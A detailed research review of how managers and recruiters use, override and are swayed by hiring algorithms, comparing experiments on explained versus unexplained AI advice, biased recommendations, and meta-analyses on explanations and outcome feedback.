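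At the online fashion retailer Zalando, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues tested what happened when the company blocked staff from intervening in its algorithms' decisions. Profits rose significantly on average, but the effect varied between products. The researchers had predicted how well each product would do after the proposed intervention. Where they predicted especially poor results, the interventions did harm, and the harm was smaller where the predicted results were better. So it may be possible to identify and block only the overrides most likely to be mistakes. This would be difficult in hiring, because employers don't see how rejected applicants would have performed.

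Managers can do better than an algorithm when they have information it lacks. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where analysts received lists of cases put together by either a manager or an algorithm. The share of cases completed on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm. A plausible reason is that managers have a good idea of which analyst can handle which case. The experiment also tested suggested completion dates, which support people's work without taking over the assignment of cases. These dates were randomly assigned to cases and raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points.

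The Peruvian managers were replaced outright, so their success is evidence that local knowledge is valuable, not that managers should override individual recommendations. Hiring managers also have some local knowledge, such as what a team is missing, but Kuncel and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that a general feel for people counts as local knowledge.

People may also keep making bad overrides because the results are misleading. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* describes shop staff who ordered less than an automated system proposed after a product had sold out, when they would be expected to order more. The paper attributes this to censorship bias. Once the shelf is empty, the till records no more sales, so the sales figures understate demand. Staff who treat those figures as the full demand order too little, and the product sells out again.

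Something similar could happen to a hiring manager who rejects people with short careers when the algorithm recommends inviting them. Only the applicants the manager invites can succeed or fail, and if they do well, the manager may conclude that a short career is a good reason for rejection.

Managers also reject advice out of habit. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied managers at the fashion retailer Zara, who set prices during clearance sales. In a 2008 pilot, a system that recommended prices to maximise revenue increased revenue by almost 6 per cent. After Zara introduced it more widely in 2010, managers often ignored it. They kept their old habits of watching how quickly the stock would run out and trying to keep the number of different prices small. In countries where Zara owned the shops, managers were 2.3 per cent more likely to depart from the recommendation for each additional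 week needed to clear the stock, and 6.8 per cent more likely for each additional price to set.

Zara then showed managers on screen the revenue measure that the system was designed to maximise, but this had no significant effect on how often they followed the advice. Later it added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a figure was good or bad. With both changes in place, franchise managers followed the recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often, up from 46.4 per cent, and overall revenue increased.

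Zara did not assign these changes at random, so Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca had to estimate their effect by comparing trends between groups. Still, the case counts against the idea that making a system easier to understand always encourages people to reject it. The added information showed managers the system's goal and the likely result of a price, and gave them nothing to troubleshoot. A comparable display in hiring would show how earlier recruits with similar scores had performed, next to the average for all recruits.

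### Letting users adjust or design the rule

Managers may accept a rule more readily if they have some control over it. In a 2018 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, cited by Dargnies and colleagues, people became much more willing to use an algorithm's forecasts when they could modify them slightly. The paper's title describes the algorithms as imperfect, so control seems to help even when people know that the algorithm makes mistakes.

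A tight limit on adjustments also limits the damage they can do. If managers using the example rule may change any score by up to 5 points, they can reverse the recommendation only for applicants who score from 65 to just under 75. The rule gives these applicants similar scores, so a bad adjustment there usually does less harm than rejecting someone with a score of 95. But managers sometimes have a good reason for a large change. If the form recorded A's experience as 0 instead of 40, A would lose 8 points, and a manager limited to 5 could restore only 5 of them. Employers therefore need to let managers correct factual errors separately from adjusting the score.

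A more ambitious approach is to let managers choose the weights. Paczulla's master's thesis on selection decisions cites Neumann and colleagues (2021), among others, for the view that decision-makers can set the weights themselves if they apply them consistently. The lens model shows why this could work. In the earlier example, the manager's unaided judgement had a validity of 0.32, and applying the same manager's usual weights mechanically raised it to 0.40. The best formula had a validity of 0.50, but managers would benefit from it only if they were willing to use it.

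Suppose a share u of managers would accept the best formula and a share v would accept one with their own weights, while everyone else goes on judging holistically. Average validity is then

best formula: 0.32 + 0.18u

own weights: 0.32 + 0.08v

The second option is better only if v is more than 2.25 times u. If 34 per cent of managers accepted the best formula, as in the baseline group of Dargnies and colleagues' experiment, about 77 per cent would have to accept their own. If more than 44 per cent accepted the best formula, self-chosen weights would do worse even if every manager used them. The 2.25 ratio is based on invented numbers, and it would be lower if managers' weights were closer to the best ones. The example still shows why an employer should measure validity as well as use before adopting this remedy.

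Training could improve both figures if it taught managers why consistent weights predict better and helped them choose sensible ones. It would not remove every obstacle, because practitioners who combine information by judgement often say they have no formula or that other people in the organisation would not accept one.

Involving respected colleagues, as Tapestry did, is another way to win acceptance. But their approval can make people trust a bad rule as easily as a good one, unless they have checked its recommendations against results. Letting managers choose the weights carries a similar risk, because a manager who overvalues unbroken careers will build that preference into the formula, which will then apply it to every applicant. The preference is at least written down, so someone else can question it. The manager also has to keep the weights fixed once applications arrive, because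 changing them for one impressive applicant brings back the inconsistency the formula was meant to remove.

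## Experiments with recruiters and hiring tasks

Few hiring experiments both show people a recommendation for each applicant, as a screening tool does at work, and vary the explanation. Experiments with professional recruiters have mostly tested other things, such as the effects of wrong or unusually accurate advice.

### The same recommendation with and without an explanation

Hofeditz, Clausen and colleagues (2022), in *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management to mitigate bias*, compared AI recommendations with and without explanations (XAI stands for explainable AI). They tested whether the recommendations reduced discrimination in hiring, and whether explaining them made people more willing to follow them. The study was set in Germany and had 194 participants, of whom about two-thirds were students and 55 had experience in HR.

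Participants believed they were testing a prototype that used AI to pre-select candidates, but the researchers had scripted every rating and recommendation. For each of three jobs, participants saw six pairs of candidates and chose one from each pair. Star ratings showed the candidates' qualifications. Both candidates in a pair had the same total number of stars, spread slightly differently across skills such as languages and programming. In three of the six pairs, one candidate belonged to a group that often faces discrimination: people with Turkish names for the IT job, people in their fifties for the project management job, and women for the accounting job.

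Half of the participants saw recommendations, which in these pairs always favoured that candidate. Half read an explanation of the system before they started. The table shows how often each group chose that candidate, so 50 per cent would mean no preference.

| | Turkish name | Older | Woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation, no explanation | 70% | 64% | 48% |
| Explanation only | 60% | 63% | 49% |
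| Unexplained recommendation | 66% | 78% | 59% |
| Explained recommendation | 81% | 75% | 66% |

Even without an explanation, the recommendation led people to choose older candidates and women significantly more often, but not candidates with Turkish names.

The last two rows isolate the effect of explaining the advice. Participants with explained recommendations chose Turkish-named candidates 15 points more often than those with unexplained ones. They chose older candidates 3 points less often and women 7 points more often. Hofeditz and colleagues found that the explanation significantly changed the effect of the recommendation only for Turkish-named candidates. Part of that result comes from participants who had no recommendation. Among them, those who read the explanation chose Turkish-named candidates 10 points less often, and the researchers' test combines this difference with the 15-point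 one. Even so, a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that the 15-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The explanation used a short text and a diagram to describe how the system processed applications, but gave no weights and no reasons for recommending any particular candidate. Participants also read in the text that a panel of experts had chosen the characteristics the system used, that its evaluations were objective, and that it aimed to encourage more ethical decisions by increasing diversity. Some participants may have followed the advice because experts had approved the system, as the allocators at Tapestry did when they knew that respected colleagues had helped to build theirs. Others may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see and chosen accordingly. The stated aim cannot have been enough by itself to change people's choices,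 because those who read it without seeing recommendations did not choose noticeably more candidates from any of the three groups.

The experiment can't show whether the explanation improved anyone's decisions, because the candidates in each pair had equal totals, so neither was the right choice. It is also hard to judge how fair the choices were. People without advice chose the Turkish-named candidate in 70 per cent of the pairs, although previous research has found strong discrimination against Turkish applicants in Germany. About half of their reasons for their choices in the IT job mentioned programming, methods or software skills, so the small differences in star ratings may have mattered more than the names. A few participants were still openly hostile, and one wrote, "I would not invite a Turk."

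### Recruiters who receive a wrong recommendation

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, studied 694 French professionals who took part in selecting staff, about half of whom had at least three years' experience of it. Each read an advertisement for an HR manager and summaries of two CVs. The task had a right answer, because one candidate matched the requirements exactly and the other had weaker experience, education, language skills and management skills. Four HR experts had checked that the material was realistic.

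The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five groups. One group received no recommendation. The other four groups received a recommendation for either the suitable or the unsuitable candidate, from either an algorithm or the head of a recruitment agency. Participants then rated both candidates on a ten-point scale and the trustworthiness of the advice on a nine-point scale. The averages below are calculated from the paper's regression results. A positive rating gap means participants preferred the suitable candidate.

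| | Rating gap | Trust in the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.54 | n/a |
| Algorithm, right | 0.63 | 6.63 |
| Algorithm, wrong | −0.20 | 6.50 |
| Human expert, right | 0.77 | 7.11 |
| Human expert, wrong | 0.32 | 6.90 |

When the algorithm was wrong, recruiters rated the unsuitable candidate slightly higher than the suitable one. They had both CVs and could have caught the mistake, but the difference between the candidates was not obvious to everyone. In a pilot study, more than a third of the people who received no advice also put the unsuitable candidate first.

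Compared with no advice, the right recommendation from the algorithm widened the gap by only 0.09 points, while the wrong one narrowed it by 0.74. If both figures were exact, the algorithm would have to be right about 89 per cent of the time just to match the average gap without advice. The 0.09-point increase is small enough to be due to chance, so the true break-even rate could be well above or below 89 per cent. Even so, the imbalance gives employers reason to doubt that experienced staff will benefit from good advice and ignore bad advice.

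Recruiters trusted the algorithm almost as much when it was wrong as when it was right, and the difference was not statistically significant. They trusted the human expert more than the algorithm, yet the expert's wrong recommendation seems to have misled them less. That last comparison is uncertain, because Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux found no significant difference between the two sources in how much a wrong recommendation reduced the gap. The advice also differed in form, since the expert's came as excerpts from phone conversations and the algorithm's as a ranking of candidates by how well they matched the job.

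Recruiters who felt more competent at recruiting trusted the algorithm more, although the researchers had expected the opposite. Those who had already used such tools at work trusted it slightly less. Years of recruiting experience and the number of applications they screened made no significant difference.

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux did not give any participants the reasons for the algorithm's advice. Reasons might have exposed this kind of mistake, since anyone could check the CV for what the unsuitable candidate lacked.

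### Does a better algorithm make recruiters careless?

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that an employer's attempt to avoid the problem by buying a more accurate algorithm can backfire, because people pay less attention when they expect the advice to be right. The manuscript, from Harvard Business School's Laboratory for Innovation Science, lists no journal, so it may not have been peer-reviewed.

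He begins with a mathematical model. An algorithm gives each applicant a signal s between 0 and 1, and higher values suggest a better applicant. If p is the share of good applicants and a is the algorithm's precision, a recruiter who sees the signal should believe that the applicant is good with probability

p × sᵃ⁻¹ / (p × sᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − p) × (1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹)

In the model, the recruiter can follow the signal or check the application at a cost C. Checking always reveals the right answer, and a right decision is worth 1, so checking is worth 1 − C.

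Suppose that half of the applicants are good, the effort of checking lowers the recruiter's payoff by 0.1, and the signal is 0.8. With a precision of 2, the recruiter is 80 per cent sure that the applicant is good. Checking has a payoff of 0.9, compared with 0.8 for relying on the signal, so the recruiter checks and makes the right decision. With a precision of 3, the same signal makes the recruiter 94 per cent sure, so the recruiter doesn't check and is wrong about 6 per cent of the time. The recruiter is better off, but the employer gets worse decisions from a better algorithm. If precision keeps rising, the mistakes eventually disappear.

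To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters at their usual hourly rates, which averaged about $40, and promised a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview. He told them to judge only mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey in which adults had taken a maths test, so he could check the decision on every applicant, including those the recruiters rejected. This solves the problem of missing outcomes, although a maths score measures only one part of job performance.

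One group worked without an algorithm. The other groups received recommendations that were right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent, or practically always. Dell'Acqua told each recruiter how accurate their algorithm was. Recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback, and the remaining 32 counted towards the results. The table combines the unaided group's averages with the estimated effect of each algorithm.

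| Algorithm | Right decisions by recruiters | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 |
| Right about 75% of the time | 75.4% | 30 |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74.4% | 19 |
| Practically always right | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75 per cent algorithm spent about ten seconds longer on each application than any other group. They were also correct one percentage point more often than those with the 85 per cent algorithm, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52).

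The claim that the better algorithm made recruiters less accurate depends on a second measure. Recruiters also stated how confident they were in each decision, and Dell'Acqua combined this with the decision to score accuracy from 1 to 10. On this scale, the group with the weaker algorithm scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). He had registered both measures in advance, so he did not choose the second one after seeing the results. But employers need to decide whom to interview, and the experiment found no reliable difference in the accuracy of those decisions.

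Carelessness also does not explain the largest loss in the table. A recruiter who simply accepted every recommendation from the 85 per cent algorithm would have been right about 85 per cent of the time. The recruiters who used it were right 74 per cent of the time, so they must have overridden far more right recommendations than wrong ones. Those with the nearly perfect algorithm also lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy by disagreeing with it. Recruiters with the weaker algorithm spent more time and were about as accurate as the algorithm alone.

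The model can't capture this because it assumes that effort leads to the right answer, but unaided recruiters in the experiment were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that his assumption rules out the case in which an overconfident person gives too little weight to advice from a more accurate algorithm. That case fits his data on the better algorithms at least as well as the one his title describes.

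A further analysis in the paper estimates that following the advice more often lowered accuracy among recruiters with the two imperfect algorithms. The estimate is not significant for the decisions themselves. It also assumes that the type of algorithm affected accuracy only through how often recruiters followed it. This is doubtful because the algorithms gave advice of different quality and led recruiters to spend different amounts of time.

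It is uncertain how often recruiters followed the advice. Dell'Acqua reports rates of about 85 per cent for the nearly perfect algorithm, 74 per cent for the one that was 85 per cent accurate, and 53 per cent for the one that was 75 per cent accurate. But recruiters who ignored the weakest algorithm completely, and were as accurate as the unaided group, would have agreed with it about 61 per cent of the time by chance. The ranking is plausible, but the exact rates may measure something other than simple agreement.

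Experienced recruiters seemed to benefit more from the weaker algorithm, gaining about 3 points over those without an algorithm, while less experienced ones gained almost nothing. With the nearly perfect algorithm, experienced recruiters gained 11 points and the others 17. Dell'Acqua concludes that experts are more likely to depart from advice, which helps when the advice is flawed and hurts when it isn't. He does not report testing whether the two groups differed significantly, and he identified experts by recruiters' own reports of having considerable experience.

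Recruiters received no explanations of the recommendations, but the instructions disclosed each algorithm's accuracy and stated that the two imperfect algorithms made their mistakes on candidates who were "close calls". Stated accuracy always matched actual accuracy, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the disclosure from the effect of the advice itself. It does show that recruiters who know an algorithm is right 85 per cent of the time may still reject much of its good advice.

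### Advice that favours one group

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a paper from a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested whether people correct racially biased recommendations. For each job, the 528 participants had four minutes to read a short description, look at five CVs and pick three people to interview. Surati and colleagues note that the participants did not include HR professionals.

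Wilson and colleagues used a language model to write the work histories, asked 40 other people to rate them, and kept the ones with the most similar ratings. They then added names and memberships of student and community organisations that signalled whether a candidate was White, Black, Asian or Hispanic. All the candidates were men. Because the CVs were about equally good, people who ignored race should have chosen White and non-White candidates at about the same rate.

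Each participant worked once without recommendations and once with recommendations that treated White and non-White candidates equally. They also worked once with moderately biased recommendations and once with severely biased ones, which favoured White candidates in some versions and non-White candidates in others. The researchers simulated the recommendations but took the moderate level of bias from tests of real language models. In high-status jobs, for example, those models had favoured White candidates over Black ones about 84 per cent of the time. The severely biased recommendations always favoured the same group.

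In an experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people chose White and non-White candidates equally often when they had no advice or neutral advice. When the advice favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90 per cent of the time, and it made little difference which group it was. According to the trade publication HR Dive, people's choices matched moderately biased advice and were only slightly less biased than severely biased advice. Wilson and colleagues say that earlier studies disagreed about whether people reduce or amplify an algorithm's bias, but participants in their experiment mostly reproduced it.

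Previous experience of hiring or of using AI did not protect people from being influenced by the algorithm's advice. The effect depended partly on their opinion of the advice, but under certain conditions it influenced even some people who thought it was poor or unimportant. Employers therefore can't assume that managers who say they ignore the algorithm actually do.

Wilson and colleagues' experiment helps to show what explanations of individual recommendations would miss, although it did not vary explanations. All the main candidates had suitable work histories, so a tool could have given a true and relevant reason for recommending any of them. A manager could check each reason against the CV, find it correct, and still produce a shortlist of almost entirely White candidates. Like the hidden factors in language models' decisions, the bias would show only across many recommendations, and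 each participant saw just one moderately biased set.

By this standard, the recommendations in Hofeditz and colleagues' experiment were also severely biased. Whenever a pair included a Turkish-named, older or female candidate, the system recommended that person over an equally qualified rival. Hofeditz and colleagues regarded this as a way to counter discrimination, and employers may have good reasons to want it. But participants read an explanation that the system judged candidates by objective criteria, and for one of the three jobs this explanation made them considerably more willing to follow the recommendations. A similar explanation could presumably make people more willing to follow a system that favoured a group the employer did not want to favour.

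Some participants took an implicit association test before they screened the CVs, and this did change their choices, although it gave them no information about the algorithm. The test measures how quickly people connect pairs of ideas, in this case race and social status, and employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. Taking it first increased by 13 per cent the selection of candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and status. Like the warning about unusual apartments described earlier, it may have worked by drawing attention to something people would otherwise have overlooked. The test would not always make a shortlist fairer, because if the algorithm already favours candidates who defy the stereotype, the test would add to the imbalance.

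### How recruiters see their own control

Surati and colleagues' interviews with recruiters in late 2025 help explain why experimental results may not fully carry over to the workplace. In an experiment, the algorithm usually contributes only a recommendation. As the first section described, these recruiters also used AI to write job criteria and scoring rubrics, yet felt that they alone made the decisions.

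This limits what an explanation of a score can achieve. Suppose a language model drafts the criteria for an office manager job and includes experience with a particular software package that the job hardly requires. The screening tool later explains that an applicant scored poorly because she lacks that experience. The explanation is accurate, and the HR manager can confirm it in her CV, but the model made the mistake earlier, when it drafted the criteria. To catch it, the HR manager would have to question the criterion itself, and an explanation that presents it as a settled requirement does not encourage that.

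Recruiters also need to know the job to question an explanation. Surati and colleagues found signs that reliance on generative AI was eroding recruiters' expertise and their ability to judge when to use AI at all, especially among junior staff. A recruiter who has never had to work out what a job requires will find it harder to recognise a bad reason for rejecting someone. If recruiters are losing this expertise, explanations could become less useful over time even if their quality stays the same.

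Many of the recruiters felt they had to keep using the tools. Management had told some to adopt them, and others needed to work faster or to cope with applicants who used AI themselves. Applicants' use of AI also made recruiters trust written applications less, so some relied on "vibe checks", or general impressions of a person. Research on holistic judgement suggests that overrides based on such impressions are unlikely to help, and Surati and colleagues warn that the impressions may make discrimination worse.

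The recruiters reported only small gains in efficiency and no major improvement in how well the people they placed suited the jobs. They were relying on memory, and nobody compared the placements with what would have happened without AI. Only 19 of the 560 people the researchers approached through LinkedIn took part, so they may have had unusually strong views.

### What each hiring study can show

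The table includes three studies from earlier sections because each has something the experiments in this section lack. McLaughlin and Spiess knew which applicants were good, Dargnies and colleagues measured how well people did at an actual task, and Kalff and Simbeck showed explanations to HR managers.

| Study | Who took part | What counted as right | Explained advice compared with unexplained? | Best evidence on |
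|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofeditz and colleagues | 194 people, mostly students | Nothing, as candidates had equal ratings | Yes | Whether a general explanation changes whom people choose |
| Kalff and Simbeck | 410 HR managers | Correct answers about a dashboard | Yes, but the unexplained version always came first | Whether managers understand explanations |
| Dargnies and colleagues | 754 people acting as managers | Picking the worker who did better at an online job | Formula shown to some, but no individual recommendations | Willingness to hand decisions to an algorithm |
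| McLaughlin and Spiess | 1,083 people online | Identifying invented applicants defined as good | No, everyone with advice received an explanation | Which rules complement what people know |
| Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux | 694 professionals who select staff | Preferring the CV that fitted the job | No | How right and wrong advice affect recruiters |
| Dell’Acqua | 181 recruiters | Identifying applicants with high maths scores | No, only the accuracy figure varied, along with actual accuracy | How the algorithm's quality affects effort and accuracy |
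| Wilson and colleagues | 528 people, no HR professionals | Choosing equally qualified groups at equal rates | No | Whether people correct biased advice |
| Surati and colleagues | 22 recruiters | Nothing, as these were interviews | No | How recruiters understand their own role |

None of these studies gave professional recruiters the same recommendations with and without explanations and compared their choices with a known right answer. A researcher could do this with Dell'Acqua's materials by showing all recruiters the 85 per cent algorithm's recommendations, adding explanations for half of the recruiters, and counting separately how often each group followed right advice and overrode wrong advice.

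Such an experiment would need more people than his did. After he excluded recruiters who failed an attention check, he had about 40 in each group, and his estimates of the difference between two groups had a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. With that much error, a researcher would probably miss a real improvement of 3 points about half the time. Doubling the number of recruiters in each group would raise the chance of detecting it to about 80 per cent.

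## The average effect of explanations and the part played by feedback

Several meta-analyses now cover explanations and AI advice. They reduce the problem of small samples by averaging results across many experiments, most of them on tasks other than hiring. Their findings seem contradictory, mainly because they compare explained advice with different baselines.

### What a pooled effect measures

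Experiments differ in how hard their tasks are and how much people's scores vary, so researchers first convert each result to a common scale:

standardized effect = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores differ from person to person. If explanations raise average accuracy from 74 to 75 per cent and the standard deviation is 12 points, the effect is 1/12 of a standard deviation, or about 0.08. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.5 medium. Many report a version called Hedges' g, which corrects for the fact that estimates from small experiments tend to be too large.

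A meta-analysis then averages these effects, giving more weight to the more precise experiments. The analyses described here assume that the true effect of explanations varies between settings, so the pooled effect is an average over settings. It can therefore be close to zero even if explanations helped in some experiments and did harm in others.

The choice of comparison can change even the sign of the result. Suppose that people are right 68 per cent of the time alone, 74 per cent with unexplained advice and 75 per cent with explained advice, while the algorithm alone is right 78 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of 12 points, the effects are:

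| Explained advice (75%) compared with | Difference | Standardized effect |
|---|---|---|
| People alone (68%) | +7 points | 0.58 |
| People with unexplained advice (74%) | +1 point | 0.08 |
| The better of people or algorithm alone (78%) | −3 points | −0.25 |

Only the second row isolates the effect of explanations. A vendor could quote the first row and a critic the third, even though both rows describe the same decisions. These numbers are invented, but they are close to the published averages for the three comparisons.

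### Explained advice against unexplained advice

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, made an early estimate from nine articles. Explained advice had an effect of 0.59 standard deviations compared with no help (95 per cent interval 0.39 to 0.79), but only 0.07 compared with unexplained advice (−0.15 to 0.30). With a standard deviation of 12 points, the second interval runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of nearly 4. Nine articles were therefore too few to establish a useful effect or to rule one out.

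Schemmer and colleagues also estimated that, in another, similar study, the true effect of explained compared with unexplained advice would probably lie between −0.59 and 0.74. An employer adding explanations to a particular tool could therefore see a considerable gain or loss, even if the average effect is close to zero. Schemmer and colleagues' broad definition of an explanation included showing the algorithm's confidence in its answer, which Bansal and colleagues treated as part of unexplained advice.

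*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covers three times as many articles. The 27 articles contain 33 studies, all on classification tasks, in which people choose between set answers such as "genuine" and "fake". Haag included only studies in which each participant saw one form of help, which avoids the order effects that complicate Kalff and Simbeck's dashboard experiment.

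| Comparison | Participants | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against unexplained advice | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

With a standard deviation of 12 points, these effects would be gains of about 6 points and 1 point. The two rows come from different sets of experiments, so the difference between them only approximates the value of the advice. But it is large enough to support Haag's conclusion that most of the gain comes from the AI's advice and little from the explanation.

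The small effect did not depend on any single study. When Haag removed five unusual results, the average barely changed (0.10), and most of the disagreement between studies disappeared. Explanations seem to have had a similar, slight effect in most of these experiments and a very different one in a few.

Newer experiments also give mixed results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent but did not measurably change how often they overrode wrong advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), adding an explanation after the AI's prediction did not make people more accurate, whether the prediction was right or wrong.

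### Weaker studies report larger gains

Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in its design or reporting had distorted the result. Some studies, for instance, did not describe how they assigned participants to groups, and some dropped eligible participants after assigning them. He rated the risk as low in 17 studies, intermediate in 12, and high in 4.

| Risk of bias | Effect of explained against unexplained advice | 95% interval |
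|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Leaving out the high-risk studies reduced the overall effect to 0.07, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.15. Based on the better studies, it is uncertain whether explanations improve accuracy on average. Even at the top of that interval, the gain would be less than 2 points on a task with a standard deviation of 12, so a large average benefit is unlikely for tasks of this kind.

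### No clear winner among types of explanation

A small average effect could hide one good type of explanation among several poor ones. Haag estimated an effect of 0.11 for feature attributions (interval 0.02 to 0.19), 0.07 for showing similar cases (−0.14 to 0.27) and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations (−0.26 to 0.21). Only the first is distinguishable from zero, but the intervals overlap heavily and a test found no significant difference between the three types (p = 0.49). The estimate for counterfactuals is too imprecise to rule out a benefit as large as the one for feature attributions.

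Haag suggests that the effect of an explanation depends on how well it suits the task. Applicant A's points for each criterion would help a manager check the marks against the CV. Knowing that A needed 60 for experience would be more useful to someone advising A on how to get the job next time. Haag could not test this idea because the studies did not report enough information.

His analysis also offers little guidance on some of the choices an employer faces. He grouped explanations of a model's overall logic with feature attributions for single cases, so the results do not show whether managers would do better with the whole rule or with reasons for each score. Most of the explanations were post hoc, which leaves Rudin's case for interpretable models largely untested. He excluded tasks in which people rank options or estimate a quantity, although managers often rank applicants.

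### People with an algorithm against the better of the two

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used the strictest comparison, which sets people working with AI against whichever of the two performs better alone. Across 370 results from 106 experiments, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two (effect size −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07), although they performed better than people alone (0.64). The shortfall was slightly larger for tasks that involved choosing between options (−0.27).

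Results with explanations did not differ significantly from results without them, and the same was true of showing the AI's confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to both. This part of their analysis is consistent with Haag's, but it is weaker evidence because it compares results across experiments that also differ in their tasks and algorithms, while Haag compares groups within the same experiment.

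Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the pair did better than either alone, by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 69 per cent. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

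This is discouraging for employers, because research comparing formulas with expert judgement suggests that a sound selection formula usually predicts job performance better than a manager does. Hiring would then be more like the hotel review task than the bird task, and managers who can override the formula would tend to make its results worse, whether or not they were given an explanation.

### Explanations when people learn the right answer

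People might make better use of explanations if they could learn from their mistakes. For example, a screening tool might tend to be wrong about applicants whose scores depend mostly on experience. A manager who sees both the points for each criterion and how each recruit turned out can notice this pattern and check such applicants more carefully. A manager who sees only the outcomes can learn how often the tool is wrong but has less information for working out when, and one who sees only the points cannot discover the problem.

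Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, looked for this effect in the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had analysed. Participants received outcome feedback in only ten. The typical study lasted one session, with about 30 cases and no practice, and all the studies took place in artificial settings. The table compares people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

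| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

When people received explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. When they received both, the combination tended to do better, although the interval includes zero. Feedback made little difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help people and AI together outperform either alone only when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is.

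That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The 0.30 is an average of only 24 results, and no study in the collection randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Studies with feedback may have differed in other ways that helped their participants. Berger and colleagues checked the characteristics recorded in the original analysis, such as the type of task, and the pattern remained, but they could not check unrecorded ones.

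The baseline is also a problem, because none of these figures compares explained with unexplained advice. In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review task, participants received feedback after every review. Those who saw a basic explanation did better than both the algorithm and people working alone, but so did those who received the same feedback and saw only the recommendation and the algorithm's confidence, and the two groups did equally well. Berger and colleagues' measure would count the first group's result as a success for explanations with feedback, even though the explanation did not improve performance.

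### An experiment that varied both

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, directly tested the effects of explanations and feedback. They ran the same experiment twice, with 800 people from one online panel and 711 from another. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and how the two had rated each other, then estimated the chance that the couple would want a second date. They then went through the couples again with an AI's prediction and could revise their estimates. Ten couples counted towards the results.

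The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six groups. A third of participants saw no explanation, a third saw a bar chart of the factors that mattered most to the model overall, and a third saw a chart of the factors behind each prediction. Half of each third also learned, after every revised estimate, whether the couple had wanted a second date. The table shows how much the average error fell after people saw the AI's predictions.

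| | No explanation | Global explanation | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 14.6% | 17.0% | 15.8% |
| Outcome feedback | 18.5% | 22.1% | 21.4% |

Average error fell in all six groups, as the researchers had expected, because the AI was on average more accurate than the participants. But between 21 and 24 per cent of the estimates in each group got worse. Feedback reduced error further by a statistically significant amount in the first experiment but not in the second. Neither kind of explanation had a detectable effect on accuracy in either experiment. In the table, explanations seem to help slightly more when people also have feedback, as Berger and colleagues would predict, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

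Ten couples may be too few to learn much from, and a single yes or no is weak evidence of whether a prediction of 60 per cent was a good one. The experiment therefore does not rule out that explanations and feedback work well together over a longer period. But because it assigned both at random, it is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between unrelated studies. Berger and colleagues cite its published version when they call for researchers to vary feedback experimentally.

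Feedback generally led people to give the AI's predictions more weight, but after following the AI had made an estimate worse, they relied on it less for the next couple of cases and tended to make larger errors. This analysis was exploratory. If managers react the same way, one disappointing recruit could lead them to reject the tool's next good recommendation.

### Why managers get so little feedback

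Berger and colleagues point out that people learn well from feedback only when it is accurate and quick. In hiring, feedback is usually noisy and late. A supervisor may need a year to judge a new recruit, and the rating will also reflect the recruit's team, the supervisor's preferences and luck.

Managers also see few cases. A manager who hires six people a year on a tool's recommendation would take five years to reach the 30 cases of a typical experiment. If 80 per cent of the recommendations were right, the manager would see only about six mistakes in that time, and the vendor may well have changed the rule before then.

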